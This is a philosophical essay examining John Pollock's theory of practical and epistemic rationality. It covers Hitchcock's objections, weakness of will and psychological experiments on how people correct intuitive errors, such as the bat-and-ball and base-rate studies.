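Suppose a man is deciding whether to walk up a hill on Saturday. There is a 70% chance of sunshine, in which case he would like his situation to degree 8, and a 30% chance of rain, in which case he would like it to degree 2. The expected likability of the walk is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. If he stays at home, he is certain of a 6. The walk is slightly better, so he should go. If the chance of sunshine fell below two thirds, he should stay at home.

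The full theory is more complicated, because liking changes over time. An hour at the dentist is unpleasant, but it may prevent weeks of toothache. Pollock therefore treats the degree of liking as a rate and adds it up from the moment of choice to the end of the agent's life:

Value of a possible future = ∫ L(*t*) d*t*

The expected value of a plan is then roughly the average of this quantity over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Plans also affect one another, so an agent has to evaluate them together. If an urgent errand would leave you only ten minutes with a friend, it may be best to run the errand and postpone the visit.

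This arithmetic requires numbers for how much a person likes things, and Hitchcock doubts that people have them. Pollock thinks that we can at least compare differences. You can perhaps tell whether you prefer the hill to the sofa by more than you prefer tea to coffee. Hitchcock accepts this, but he questions the further assumptions that Pollock needs to turn such comparisons into a scale. In his earlier paper, Hitchcock was surprised that people readily rated how good they were feeling on a scale of 1 to 10, but a ready answer doesn't make the steps on the scale equal. If the walker's 8 should have been a 7, the walk comes out at 5.5 and he should stay at home.

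### What reasoning can criticise

Hitchcock counts seven kinds of state in the finished model. Fast modules produce some of them, such as many feature-likings and the desire to relieve hunger. People can use reasoning to criticize all seven, but on different grounds.

| State | What it does | Grounds for criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Represents the world | The evidence doesn't support it |
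| Situation-liking | Measures satisfaction with the present situation | Only that it rests on false or missing beliefs |
| Feature-liking | Gives a value to one feature | Situations with this feature tend not to be likable |
| Primitive desire | Sets a goal | Achieving the goal has low expected likability |
| Instrumental desire | Aims at one step of a plan | The plan is a bad one |
| Intention | Commits the agent to a plan | Another plan has higher expected likability |
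| Present-tense action desire | Starts an action now | Acting on it belongs to a bad plan or makes life less likable |

David Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". In his view, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that won't achieve the end. Pollock thinks that a desire can be irrational even when the person has all the facts. He says he knows that he always enjoys skiing when he goes, but knowing this doesn't make him want to go, and he counts that against his own rationality. He would say the same of someone who can't resist a garlicky dish even though she knows that it won't taste as good as it smells and that it will upset her stomach.

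Hume still has defenders. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argues that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. A Humean might say that Pollock has a general desire to enjoy himself and has failed to draw the obvious conclusion about skiing. If he had no such desire, the Humean would see nothing irrational in his not skiing.

Pollock does seem to disagree with Hume, but less than it first appears. On his account, agents can use reasoning to criticise any desire, including desires that don't serve some further desire. But the criticism ultimately depends on what the agent would like if it knew the facts, and reasoning cannot determine whether the agent ought to like that.

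Hitchcock illustrates an ugly consequence of this with the parents of a sick baby. Most parents would like their situation better if the baby were well. But if a parent knew all the facts and didn't care, Pollock's model would give us no grounds for calling this indifference irrational. "Morally speaking," Hitchcock writes, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster." He adds that the agent can't talk things over with others or belong to a group that makes decisions together. Even so, he thinks the model is better than Aristotle's and Bratman's, largely because it lets us criticise desires.

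Pollock could reply that indifference to a baby is a moral failing and not necessarily a rational one. That position is respectable, but it makes his standard of practical rationality fairly thin, since an agent could meet it in full and still be indifferent to a baby.

Hitchcock's other main objection concerns conflicting desires. In Pollock's model, an agent acts on its strongest present desire, and a rational agent's desires are as strong as they ought to be. Hitchcock imagines someone short of food who has a fierce desire to eat the last of the rations and only a weak desire to save them. Pollock seems to assume that in a fully rational agent, judging it better to wait would remove the desire to eat now. Hitchcock thinks it would be just as rational to keep wanting the food but not eat it. He seems right, at least if full practical rationality means that reasoning has final control over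 action, because an agent can meet that standard by leaving the rations alone while still wanting them.

### How belief and action depend on each other

Practical rationality depends on good beliefs. The man deciding about his walk can't work out its expected likability without a belief about the weather. If his 70% estimate is bad, a sensible plan based on it may go wrong.

The dependence also runs the other way, because an agent can't investigate everything. Suppose the walker could get a perfect forecast before he decides. There is a 70% chance that it would predict sunshine, in which case he would go for his walk and get an 8. Otherwise he would stay at home and get a 6. His expected likability would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, which is 1.2 more than he can expect without the forecast. So he should check the forecast if the trouble of doing so lowers his likability by less than 1.2. Finding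 out how old the hill is would not change his decision, so it has no value for this purpose.

Pollock holds that the whole point of epistemic thought is to help answer the questions that practical thought raises, which he calls "ultimate epistemic interests". Hitchcock objects that people are sometimes just curious. The first Greek cosmologists wanted to know what shape the earth was and why it stayed where it was, and he sees no practical interest behind these questions. Pollock might answer that curiosity is a practical interest because satisfying it makes one's situation more likable. But any question that anyone cares about would then count as practical, which would make Pollock's claim true almost by definition. Hitchcock's claim that interests of some kind direct a rational agent's reasoning is safer.

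In *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), Pollock goes further and argues that a theory of epistemic rationality requires a theory of practical rationality. Redirecting our own thinking is an action, so we can do it irrationally. A man who finds a lump might put off seeing a doctor because he dreads the result. His belief that the lump is probably harmless may be quite reasonable given the little evidence he has. Avoiding more evidence is a mistake in action, but it makes his beliefs worse.

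This makes it harder to hold that an agent could be fully rational in belief alone. The man's reasoning may well overrule his fast modules whenever they disagree about the lump, but it has very little evidence to work with because of what he did.

### Two minds

In Pollock's account, belief and action each involve both reasoning and fast modules. The psychologist Jonathan Evans instead proposes that people have an "old mind", which evolved early and resembles the minds of other animals, and a "new mind", which is distinctively human. As Evans and Stanovich (2013) acknowledge, this hypothesis is bolder than the contrast between fast and slow thinking because it adds a claim about how the two evolved.

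The old mind and the new mind both pursue goals. *Rationality and the illusion of choice* (Evans, 2014) gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck a key for food. The pigeon is instrumentally rational because its actions get it what it wants. The old mind in people works the same way, repeating what brought rewards in the past. The new mind can imagine possible futures and choose between them, so it can deal with problems that nobody has met before.

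But Evans thinks that only the new mind can usefully count as epistemically rational. He takes epistemic rationality to mean striving for true knowledge, which requires explicit knowledge and beliefs. The fielder's fast sense of where the ball will land may be extremely accurate, but it isn't an attempt to find out the truth about the ball.

Pollock could accept most of this, since he doesn't think that a fast module is itself rational or irrational. But Evans's view changes what it means to overrule one. When the fielder notices the telephone pole and stops trusting her sense of where the ball will land, she is correcting an estimate, and none of her goals conflict with the correction. But a gambler who decides to stay away from the roulette table and still feels drawn to it has two sets of goals in conflict. According to Evans, we call people irrational mainly when the old mind's goals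 prevail in such a conflict.

This makes it harder to justify giving reasoning final authority over action. Pollock's argument from design works well for the ball, where reasoning takes account of something the module missed. But if the old mind has different goals, the new mind's better information doesn't settle which goals to pursue. And the old mind is sometimes right. For example, a woman who has planned to work until midnight for the fifth night in a row, but badly wants to sleep, should probably go to bed.

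Pollock can resolve this problem by appealing to situation-liking, which is independent of both reasoning's goals and the person's desires. The gambler should not play if his life would be more likable without roulette, and the woman should go to bed if hers would be more likable with some sleep. On this view, reasoning has authority over a desire because it can work out what the person would like, not because its own goals are better. If the woman's reasoning has adopted a goal that would make her miserable, her reasoning is at fault, even if she carries out the plan faithfully.

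Evans would probably resist putting anyone in charge of the mind, because he thinks it is an illusion that a conscious person makes the decisions like a chief executive. Reasoning can be supreme without a chief executive. But Evans also cites evidence that people often make up reasons for what they have done, and if so, their own account of why they acted is poor evidence that reasoning prevailed.

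## Why might people be closer to full rationality in belief than in action?

People may be unreliable about why they acted, but most of us have at some point known that we were doing the wrong thing while we did it. It is much harder to catch yourself believing something you have just concluded is false. Pollock's claim that people come closer to full rationality in belief than in action fits this contrast. Hitchcock reports the claim from *Cognitive Carpentry*, along with some of the premises for it. With the missing steps supplied, the argument might run as follows:

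1. In a fully rational agent, reasoning has final priority over fast modules in both belief and action. (Pollock's definition.)
2. When people find by reasoning that a perceptual or inductive belief is wrong, they usually give it up. (Supplied.)
3. In a fully practically rational agent, finding a goal unsuitable would remove the desire for it, and finding a goal suitable would produce a desire for it. (Pollock.)
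4. People are not fully rational in either of these respects. (Pollock.)
5. They fall short here more often than they keep beliefs they have found to be wrong. (Supplied.)
6. So people are closer to full epistemic rationality than to full practical rationality. (Pollock's conclusion.)

Pollock's indifference to skiing and the diner's craving for the garlicky dish illustrate the two ways desire can fail. Pollock's remarks on the card puzzle support the supplied premise about belief, because people readily accept the right answer once someone explains it.

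But that premise covers only beliefs that people have already judged to be wrong, and they may never reach that judgement about a belief they are attached to. A man who badly wants his restaurant to survive can blame one bad month on the weather and the next on roadworks. He never judges that it is failing while still believing that it will recover. If we count only open conflicts between judgement and belief, we will miss cases like his and overestimate how rational people are in belief.

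### The cigarette and the two lines

Open conflicts between judgement and action are much more familiar than those between judgement and belief. Weakness of will, or akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, a friend offers a cigarette to a woman who gave up smoking a month ago. She concludes that taking it would be a mistake, because she knows how easily one leads to twenty, but she takes it anyway. Nobody forced her, and she hasn't changed her mind. Philosophers find this puzzling because she seems to have chosen the cigarette on purpose while believing she had a better option.

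The Müller-Lyer illusion provides a comparison. It is a drawing of two equal lines, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with its arrowheads reversed. The line with the reversed arrowheads looks longer to her. She measures both lines and finds that they are equal. They still look unequal, but she no longer believes that they are, and if she had to bet, she would trust the ruler.

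In both cases, a fast module produces something that persists after she has reasoned against it. The appearance of the lines persists, but her belief follows her reasoning. The craving for the cigarette also persists, and she acts on it.

Not everyone agrees that weakness of will is acting against one's judgement. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton considers the alternative that it is a failure to persist in one's resolutions. If the woman decides, with the cigarette in front of her, that smoking it really would be best after such a hard week, and then smokes it, she acts on her judgement but breaks her resolution. She is therefore weak-willed only on the second definition.

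This is awkward for Pollock's definition, because her reasoning did determine what she did in the end, though probably only because the craving had influenced it. She is like the restaurant owner, whose hopes affect his reasoning about the business. Hidden failures therefore occur in action as well as in belief, and we can't tell from everyday experience where they are more common.

### Must the craving go?

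Whether reasoning prevails over action also depends on which of two standards we apply. The strong standard requires reasoning to remove a desire it has found unsuitable. The weak standard requires it only to govern the act, so the woman passes if she refuses the cigarette, however much she wants it. Pollock's premise about desires expresses the strong standard. Hitchcock objects that a hungry person could be just as rational in overriding the desire to eat the last of the rations, which supports the weak standard.

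The choice of standard can greatly change the gap between belief and action. Suppose that on 20 evenings the woman concludes that she shouldn't smoke. She craves a cigarette every time but smokes on only 3 of the evenings. On 20 other occasions she concludes that something is not as it looks, and she corrects her belief on 19 of them. She scores 95% for belief. For action she scores 0% on the strong standard and 85% on the weak standard, so the gap shrinks from 95 percentage points to 10. These figures are invented, but the gap will shrink for anyone who sometimes resists a desire without losing it.

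The strong standard also compares cravings with beliefs, but a craving seems to correspond to how the lines look, not to a belief about them. If reasoning had to remove misleading appearances too, the woman would score 0% for both belief and action, because the lines never stop looking unequal. Pollock doesn't think people are irrational for seeing pink elephants, so he needs a reason to treat cravings differently.

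His model does provide one, since its agent acts on its strongest present desire. Suppose eating the last rations now has a value of 3 and saving them a value of 8, but hunger gives the desire to eat a strength of 9. Hitchcock holds that in a rational agent, the strength of a desire that comes from a plan should match the value of the rest of the plan, so the desire to save the food has a strength of 8. The agent will therefore eat the food. If reasoning reduced the desire to eat to 3, the agent would save it. So in this model, reasoning can control the act only by changing the strength of the desires.

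This explains why Pollock would want reasoning to change the desire, but the explanation depends on how his agent chooses. A designer could instead add a veto that lets the agent save the food while its desire to eat stays at 9.

Removing the craving would still make the woman much less likely to smoke. If she has a 95% chance of resisting each evening, independently of the others, her chance of getting through 30 evenings without smoking is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. This makes the craving dangerous, but it doesn't show that having it is irrational.

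The strong standard is also hard to reconcile with a claim Pollock makes in *Epistemology*. He denies that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, because they can't do it, "so that is not something we should do". People generally can't reason away a craving on the spot either. Pollock could reply that he is describing an ideal agent, not telling smokers what to do. Even so, he defines full practical rationality in terms of priority in directing actions, which fits the weak standard better. By that standard, people may still be less rational in action than in belief, but persistent cravings alone don't show this.

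### One source for both kinds of irrationality

In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock asks why people can hold unjustified beliefs. It would seem better to design an agent that couldn't engage in wishful thinking, and he admits he doesn't know why people aren't like that. In *Irrationality and cognition*, he proposes that people can be irrational in their beliefs because reflexive cognition lets them redirect their own thinking.

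The mathematicians who hesitate over long proofs use this ability well, since by default they would accept a conclusion once every step looked valid. Pollock concludes that most rules of rationality that philosophers have proposed describe only default thinking, and that someone who can redirect their thinking may be perfectly rational in breaking them. But people can also redirect their thinking for bad reasons, as the man with the lump did out of dread.

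Pollock attributes both the man's problem and the smoker's to a general difficulty in overriding shortcuts that make thinking more efficient. According to Diego Machuca's 2010 review of the chapter, Pollock traces this difficulty to evolution's failure to merge evaluative conditioning, through which people come to like or dislike things by experiencing them, with explicit reasoning about expected value. Explicit reasoning is slow and requires too much experience of the world to replace the shortcuts.

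Pollock's central example is a compulsive smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. Presumably each cigarette brings relief within seconds, which strengthens the smoker's liking for cigarettes, while the serious harm comes years later, too late to weaken it. The smoker can reason that smoking is a bad choice, but this does little to change the liking.

Two versions of Pollock's abstract differ on what people have trouble overriding. In the published version it is "built-in shortcut modules", and in an undated version it is conditioned feature-likings. The undated version makes the narrower claim, which seems more plausible, since people have little trouble trusting a ruler over their eyes. It would also explain why belief and action differ. Many desires depend on conditioned likings, but perceptual beliefs mostly don't, so people could correct those beliefs easily. The published version gives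 less reason to expect a difference, because fast modules produce beliefs as well as desires.

According to a reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Pollock holds that all practical irrationality results from failing to override heuristics and biases that we rationally believe are mistaken. The reviewer calls this thesis "bold and admittedly under-argued" and adds that the evolutionary story would need considerable empirical research to support it. Some irrational actions don't seem to fit the thesis. For example, someone might spend weeks on a pension plan and end up with a bad one because he never compared it with the alternatives, even though he never judged the output of a fast module to be mistaken.

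### Are there still two scores to compare?

If Pollock is right that all epistemic irrationality comes from this same source, every irrational belief involves a practical failure in directing one's thinking. So nobody can have more epistemic failures than practical ones. Some practical failures, such as smoking the cigarette, needn't make anyone's beliefs worse. If we compare belief and action only by counting failures, Pollock's earlier claim that people do better in belief becomes almost true by definition.

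The claim is more informative if we compare rates of failure. Suppose a man should override a shortcut on 100 occasions in directing his thinking and on 400 others in the rest of his conduct, and he fails on 30 of the first and 40 of the second. He has 30 epistemic failures and 70 practical ones, since the 30 count as both. He does better in belief by count but worse by rate, because he fails 30% of the time in directing his thinking and only 14% of the time in action as a whole.

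So we could still score belief and action separately, but the scores wouldn't measure separate abilities. If the man with the lump learned to override his dread, he would act better and also have better-informed beliefs. In Pollock's account, even correcting beliefs depends partly on desire, because people who detect a violation of rationality tend to *desire* to correct it. If people's desires often fail to follow their judgements, the desire to correct a belief presumably can too.

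I doubt, though, that every irrational belief involves a practical failure. Pollock imagines that Jones suddenly finds himself believing that 312,642 redheads live in New Zealand. Jones has no reason to think this is true or false, and Pollock says he isn't justified in believing it. If Jones never questions the belief, perhaps he has failed to direct his thinking properly. But suppose he does question it, sees that he has no reason for it, and still believes it. He has directed his thinking properly, so the fault must be in the belief itself.

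Pollock's own regress argument allows epistemic rationality to be partly separate from practical rationality. If people form some beliefs without choosing to, that process could presumably go wrong. If it sometimes does, the two are partly separate abilities, and comparing them makes more sense.

### Is there a gap to cross in belief?

Another explanation, which doesn't rely on conditioning, is that people do better in belief because judgement normally leads to belief without a further step. Once you have concluded that the two lines are equal, you normally believe it. You couldn't believe that they are unequal just by deciding to, even if someone offered you a thousand pounds. Action, as Pollock pointed out, needs a further step after the judgement.

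This explanation helps with the contrast between belief and action, but not with the one between belief and desire. The smoker can't stop craving a cigarette in return for a thousand pounds either. Since we lack direct control over both beliefs and desires, that lack can't explain why beliefs might follow reasoning more readily. The undated version of Pollock's abstract explains this difference better, because a conditioned liking may persist whatever someone concludes about its object.

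There also sometimes seems to be a gap between reaching a verdict and believing it. Jones, with his belief about New Zealand, and the mother who can't believe in her son's guilt have both reached verdicts that their beliefs don't match. Philosophers discuss a counterpart of weakness of will in belief called "epistemic akrasia", which is the subject of *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, 2021). Such cases may be rare, but if they happen at all, reaching a verdict doesn't guarantee the matching belief.

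People can also influence their beliefs indirectly, by choosing what to read or which questions to avoid. Whether this makes them irrational depends partly on which kinds of reasons can justify a belief. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of Miriam McCormick's book *Believing Against the Evidence*, McCormick thinks practical considerations can sometimes override the evidence for a belief. If she is right, some beliefs that go against the evidence shouldn't lower a person's rationality score. But her claim is about what people should believe, and doesn't show that they can believe things at will.

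In *Resisting Weakness of the Will*, Levy explains failures in action differently. He argues that weakness of will is not a psychological kind, and that we should understand it as depletion of the resources that slow thinking needs. This account gives belief no obvious advantage over action. A tired person might give in to a cigarette, but might also fail to correct a first impression if correcting it took slow thinking.

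We could compare the gap explanation with Pollock's by looking at actions that nobody is strongly tempted to avoid. Suppose a woman judges that she should move her savings to an account with a higher interest rate. It would take ten minutes, and she has no attachment to her current bank. If the step from judgement to action is difficult in itself, people should often fail to do things like this. If the main problem is conditioned likings, people should fail more often when they are trying to resist cigarettes or go to a frightening medical appointment than in cases like hers.

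Failures of both kinds are familiar. Pollock could say that the woman with the savings delays because she has a conditioned dislike of filling in forms, and he may be right. But we would need evidence of the dislike other than her delay. Otherwise, his account could explain any failure.

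## What do experiments show about how people correct their fast responses?

An observer can't tell why the woman with the savings does nothing. She may never have worked out what the higher interest rate is worth to her, or she may know what to do but be unable to bring herself to fill in the form. Experimenters can test these kinds of explanations by telling people the right answer, giving them more time, or making a correction more tedious, and seeing what changes.

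Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, lists what a person needs in order to correct a fast response. The best-known problem in this field shows how the parts fit together. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? For most people "10 cents" comes to mind at once. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. To get there from 10 cents, a person needs:

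- Knowledge. She must know enough arithmetic to find the right answer. Stanovich calls stored rules and strategies of this kind "mindware".
- Detection. She must notice that something is wrong with 10 cents.
- Override. She must hold back her first answer and replace it.

According to Thompson (2018), overriding a fast response is thought to require a person to suppress the first answer, represent the problem in another way, and then carry out the logical or numerical steps. The person needs both the mental capacity and the motivation to do this.

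When someone gets a problem wrong, it can be hard to tell whether they lack the knowledge to solve it. Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, describe a question that researchers put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the Harvard group came close, and 45% said 95%. But when other researchers gave a different group the problem in numbers of people instead of percentages, 76% got it right. Many of those who fail the first version presumably have the knowledge they need but don't see how to apply it.

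By Pollock's definition, a fast module overrides reasoning only if the person has reasoned to a contrary conclusion. Someone who never notices anything wrong with the answer "10 cents" has made a mistake, but she hasn't reached a contrary conclusion. An experiment therefore bears directly on Pollock's claim about belief and action only if its participants had the relevant knowledge and detected the conflict.

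### Where right answers come from

Evans and Stanovich argue that a fast process supplies a default answer, which reasoning may then replace. This suggests that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem think of 10 cents first and then correct it. Shane Frederick, who used the problem in his Cognitive Reflection Test, noticed that people who answered correctly often considered the tempting answer first, and some had scribbled it in the margin. Other researchers found that right answers to such problems take longer, and that people make more mistakes when they have only two seconds to judge an argument.

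Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, point out that none of this evidence shows whether people who answer correctly thought of the wrong answer first. Frederick didn't report how common the scribbles were, and someone who takes a long time to reach the right answer may have started reasoning immediately, without ever considering the wrong one.

To find out, Bago and De Neys used a two-response method that Thompson and others had developed. Participants quickly give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. Some people may reason before giving their "first" answer, so Bago and De Neys tried to make this as hard as possible. In one experiment they set a three-second deadline, roughly the time other people had needed just to read the problem and click on something. In another, participants had to remember a pattern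 of four dots while they answered, which occupies working memory. A further experiment combined the deadline with the memory task.

They used two kinds of problem in place of the bat and ball. In the base-rate problems, participants might learn that a study included 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and that one person drawn at random from it is strong. They then judged whether this person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer, so strength would have to be 199 times as common among boxers to make the odds even. The other problems were syllogisms, in which participants judged whether a conclusion follows from two premises. For instance, "roses are flowers" is true, but it doesn't follow from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water".

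These are the average results across the four experiments for problems in which the tempting answer was wrong:

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

Of the final answers that were correct, 74.8% on the base-rate problems and 87.6% on the syllogisms had been correct from the start. Neither the deadline nor the dots made such answers less common.

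What happened to the wrong first answers matters more for Pollock. Judging from the table, people corrected about 15% of them on the base-rate problems and 11% on the syllogisms. They also abandoned nearly a tenth of their right first answers. Overall, the chance to think again raised the share of right answers by about 7 percentage points on the base-rate problems and by less than 3 on the syllogisms.

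But some of the right first answers may have been lucky guesses, since each problem offered only two options. Bago and De Neys reply that people who were guessing would have done just as badly on the easy problems, where the tempting answer is also the right one, and people did much better on those. This shows that not everyone was guessing, but some people could have been. On the easy problems, 8.1% of first answers to the base-rate problems and 22.7% of those to the syllogisms were wrong. If these were all unlucky guesses, we should expect as many lucky ones on the hard problems. Luck would then explain about a quarter of the right first answers to the hard base-rate problems and about half of those to the hard syllogisms. These estimates are probably too high, because people who first got an easy syllogism wrong usually got it wrong again with unlimited time, which looks more like misunderstanding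 than guessing. Still, the evidence from the syllogisms is weaker than the 87.6% suggests.

The base-rate problems raise a different doubt, because with 995 engineers and 5 boxers, anyone who picks the bigger group will be right, whether or not they understand probability at all. According to *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, studies with less extreme numbers, such as 700 and 300, have reached inconsistent conclusions. The right answer is also less clear with those numbers, because the stereotypical answer is correct if the trait is just two and a half times as common in the smaller group.

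The bat-and-ball problem avoids this difficulty because it has no bigger group to pick. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven studies with the problem and again found that many correct answers were people's first responses, not corrections. De Neys later reviewed the evidence from several fields and argued against the assumption that fast thinking cannot produce some types of answer.

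Stanovich can accept much of this, since he counts well-practised rules among the fast processes. In his interview for Beautiful Minds, he adds that such a rule often beats the tempting answer immediately, and he thinks it is wrong to infer that all errors are fast and all correct answers slow.

The findings undermine a common explanation of why more able people do better on these problems, that they are better at correcting themselves. *The smart intuitor* tested this with the two-response method and reports that cognitive capacity predicts intuitive rather than deliberate thinking. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) offers similar evidence. When statistics and stereotypes conflicted, more able participants had trouble ignoring the statistics even when their task was to judge by the stereotype, while less able participants had trouble ignoring the stereotype when their task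 was to judge by the statistics.

None of this counts against Pollock's definition, because reasoning has nothing to override when a fast module is right. It also fits his idea that reasoning can influence the modules in advance, since someone who immediately thinks of 5 cents probably once learned to solve such problems slowly. But it means we can't treat a right answer as evidence that reasoning overrode a fast response.

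### Noticing a mistake and correcting it

The two-response method doesn't show why so many people stay wrong, but several studies suggest that they often sense something is wrong. According to Bago and De Neys, people who give the tempting wrong answer tend to take longer and be less confident than when the same kind of problem contains no conflict. In *Second-guess*, Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) describe a decade of such research as suggesting that these people can often detect that their answer is questionable.

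Researchers dispute some of this evidence, and even if it is sound, a person can feel uneasy about an answer without concluding that it is wrong. A participant may hesitate over the boxer because she notices that the stereotype conflicts with the 995 engineers, and then decide that the stereotype matters more.

An experimenter can remove the uncertainty by telling people that they are wrong. Janssen, Raoelison and De Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, did this partway through a series of bat-and-ball problems. On average, the feedback helped no more than seeing such problems repeatedly. A few participants did improve consistently, and they spent longer thinking after the feedback than the others did. Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) likewise found that most people stayed biased, while a few came to solve the problems, seemingly by intuition.

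This last result shows why it helps to record both answers in studies of training. *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, used the two-response method before and after its training. If only the final answers improved, people would have become better at correcting themselves, whereas better first answers would leave them with less to correct.

Most people, then, need more help than being told they are wrong. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, tried several kinds of help. In their first experiment, 1,210 people answered ten trick questions. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of them named Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono, and the task is to name the fifth. The answer is Mary, though "Nunu" is tempting. The participants then had an unexpected second try. Some got a hint that the tempting answer was wrong, and some could earn 10 pence for each right answer.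 With neither, they corrected an average of 13% of their mistakes, compared with 16% with the money, 23% with the hint and 27% with both.

In the second experiment, participants chose between the tempting answer and the right one, and some of them read a full explanation of the right one before their second try. With that knowledge, and knowing that they had made a mistake, they corrected 95% of their mistakes, while participants who didn't read it corrected 21%.

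To make changing an answer more trouble, Sirota and colleagues then had some participants sort ten words by their length and number of vowels every time they changed one. The rate of correction fell from 95% to 85% among people who had read the explanation, but only from 21% to 18% among those who hadn't, presumably because few of them knew what to correct.

To explain this, they borrow a model of how people decide whether a mental effort is worth making:

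Value of effort = Σ P(outcome | effort, situation) × V(outcome) − cost of effort

This resembles the formula for expected utility, with the effort of thinking subtracted. Suppose the explanation makes a woman certain of the right answer, and being right is worth 5 to her. If the effort of the word-sorting counts as 3 on the same scale, correcting her answer has a value of 2, so she should do it. If the effort counts as 7, the value is −2 and she should leave the answer alone. She would then be "rationally irrational", in the title's phrase, because her answer violates the rules of good reasoning but correcting it would take more effort than being right is worth to her.

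The participants' own reasons support this account. They rated possible reasons for leaving a mistake uncorrected on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who had read the explanation and had no words to sort, the highest-rated reason was that their answer hadn't been wrong, with an average of 5.1. Among those who had words to sort, this average was only 3.3, while the average for "too much time" was 4.2 instead of 1.8. People gave these reasons afterwards and may have partly made them up, but the sorting task also affected their behavior.

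However, it is an exaggeration to call the uncorrected answers irrational beliefs. A woman who ticks "Nunu" to avoid sorting words knows that the fifth daughter is Mary, so her belief has followed her reasoning. Arguably her action has too, because this experiment paid a flat fee and ticking "Mary" would have earned her nothing extra, so she has done nothing wrong by Pollock's standard.

The people who still insisted they had been right after reading the explanation are more relevant to belief, but there were few of them. Some of the remaining 5% of mistakes were probably slips, since 3 of the 100 people in a pilot study blamed distraction or a mistaken click.

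### Choosing what one knows is worse

An experiment on action needs participants who know which option is better and have something to gain by choosing it. The psychologists Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean without looking. Participants could draw from a small tray or from a large one that held more red beans but a lower proportion of them. They often chose the large tray, saying they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

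The participants had the knowledge and had detected the conflict but went with the fast response anyway, which looks like the failure that Pollock describes. But their choice may not have conflicted with their reasoning. Suppose the small tray has 1 red bean in 10, the large one has 7 in 100, and the prize is a dollar. A draw from the small tray is worth 10 cents on average and a draw from the large one 7 cents. Someone who enjoys seeing all those red beans may think the feeling is worth the 3-cent difference, and then her choice doesn't conflict with her reasoning. It is also unclear whether people who "felt" that they had a better chance believed it. If they did, their reasoning had failed to control what they believed as well as what they did.

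Jane Risen called it "acquiescence" when people recognise that a fast response is mistaken but go along with it anyway. Many theories had assumed that people automatically correct an error once they detect it, but she argued that detection and correction are separate steps. In superstition, her main example, a man may be quite sure that touching wood has no effect on his health and still touch it. Daniel Walco and Risen later tested the idea in experiments, which Sirota and colleagues cite as evidence that people may be fully aware of an error and still not correct it.

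People clearly can acquiesce in an intuition they believe is wrong, but how much they lose by it again matters. Touching wood takes a second and spares the man a vague unease, so he might reason that he may as well do it. If he cancelled an operation because it fell on Friday the 13th, while believing the date made no difference, it would be much harder to say that his reasoning had approved.

Many famous mistakes in decision making are less relevant to Pollock's claim. Samuels and Stich describe one in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 for certain to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble, although the options are the same. Each participant saw only one version, so none could notice the inconsistency. The wording influenced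 people's choices, but nobody was acting against a judgement they had reached.

Studies of intentions come closer to everyday weakness of will. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do, and looked at whether behaviour changed as well. A medium-to-large change in intention went with a small-to-medium change in behaviour. We can't blame all of this gap on weakness of will, because someone who intends to take up swimming may forget, fall ill, find that the pool has closed, or change her mind for a good reason.

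The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied gym members who had signed up for a monthly fee, and found that many went so seldom that they would have saved money by paying for each visit. They favour the explanation that members were overconfident about their future self-control, and so expected to go more often than they did. Weakness of will might explain why members skipped the gym, but it can't by itself explain why they chose the monthly fee.

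On this explanation, the members' costly mistake was a false belief they held on the day they signed. A member who correctly predicted that she would go three times a month would have paid by the visit, however lazy she was. Staying at home may also have been weakness of will, but we can't tell from the attendance records what members judged best on those evenings. They may have failed in belief, in action or in both.

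### Believing what one knows is unsupported

Classic experiments on belief test what people still believe after they lose their evidence. In the 1970s, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their answers, and then explained that the scores were invented. Participants who had received high scores still rated themselves as better at the task than those who had received low ones, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance.

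In Pollock's terms, the explanation is an undercutting defeater for a participant's belief that she is good at the task, so she should return to whatever she thought before. If she accepts the explanation but keeps the belief, her reasoning no longer seems to control it.

More charitably, she may have looked for an explanation of her score while she still trusted it, and remembered that she can always tell when her friends are unhappy. The experimenter's confession gave her no reason to doubt that memory. Her belief would then have a reason independent of the false score, although a poor one that she would never have looked for without it. If so, she is more like the restaurant owner, whose hopes affect his reasoning, than like the smoker, who acts against her own reasoning.

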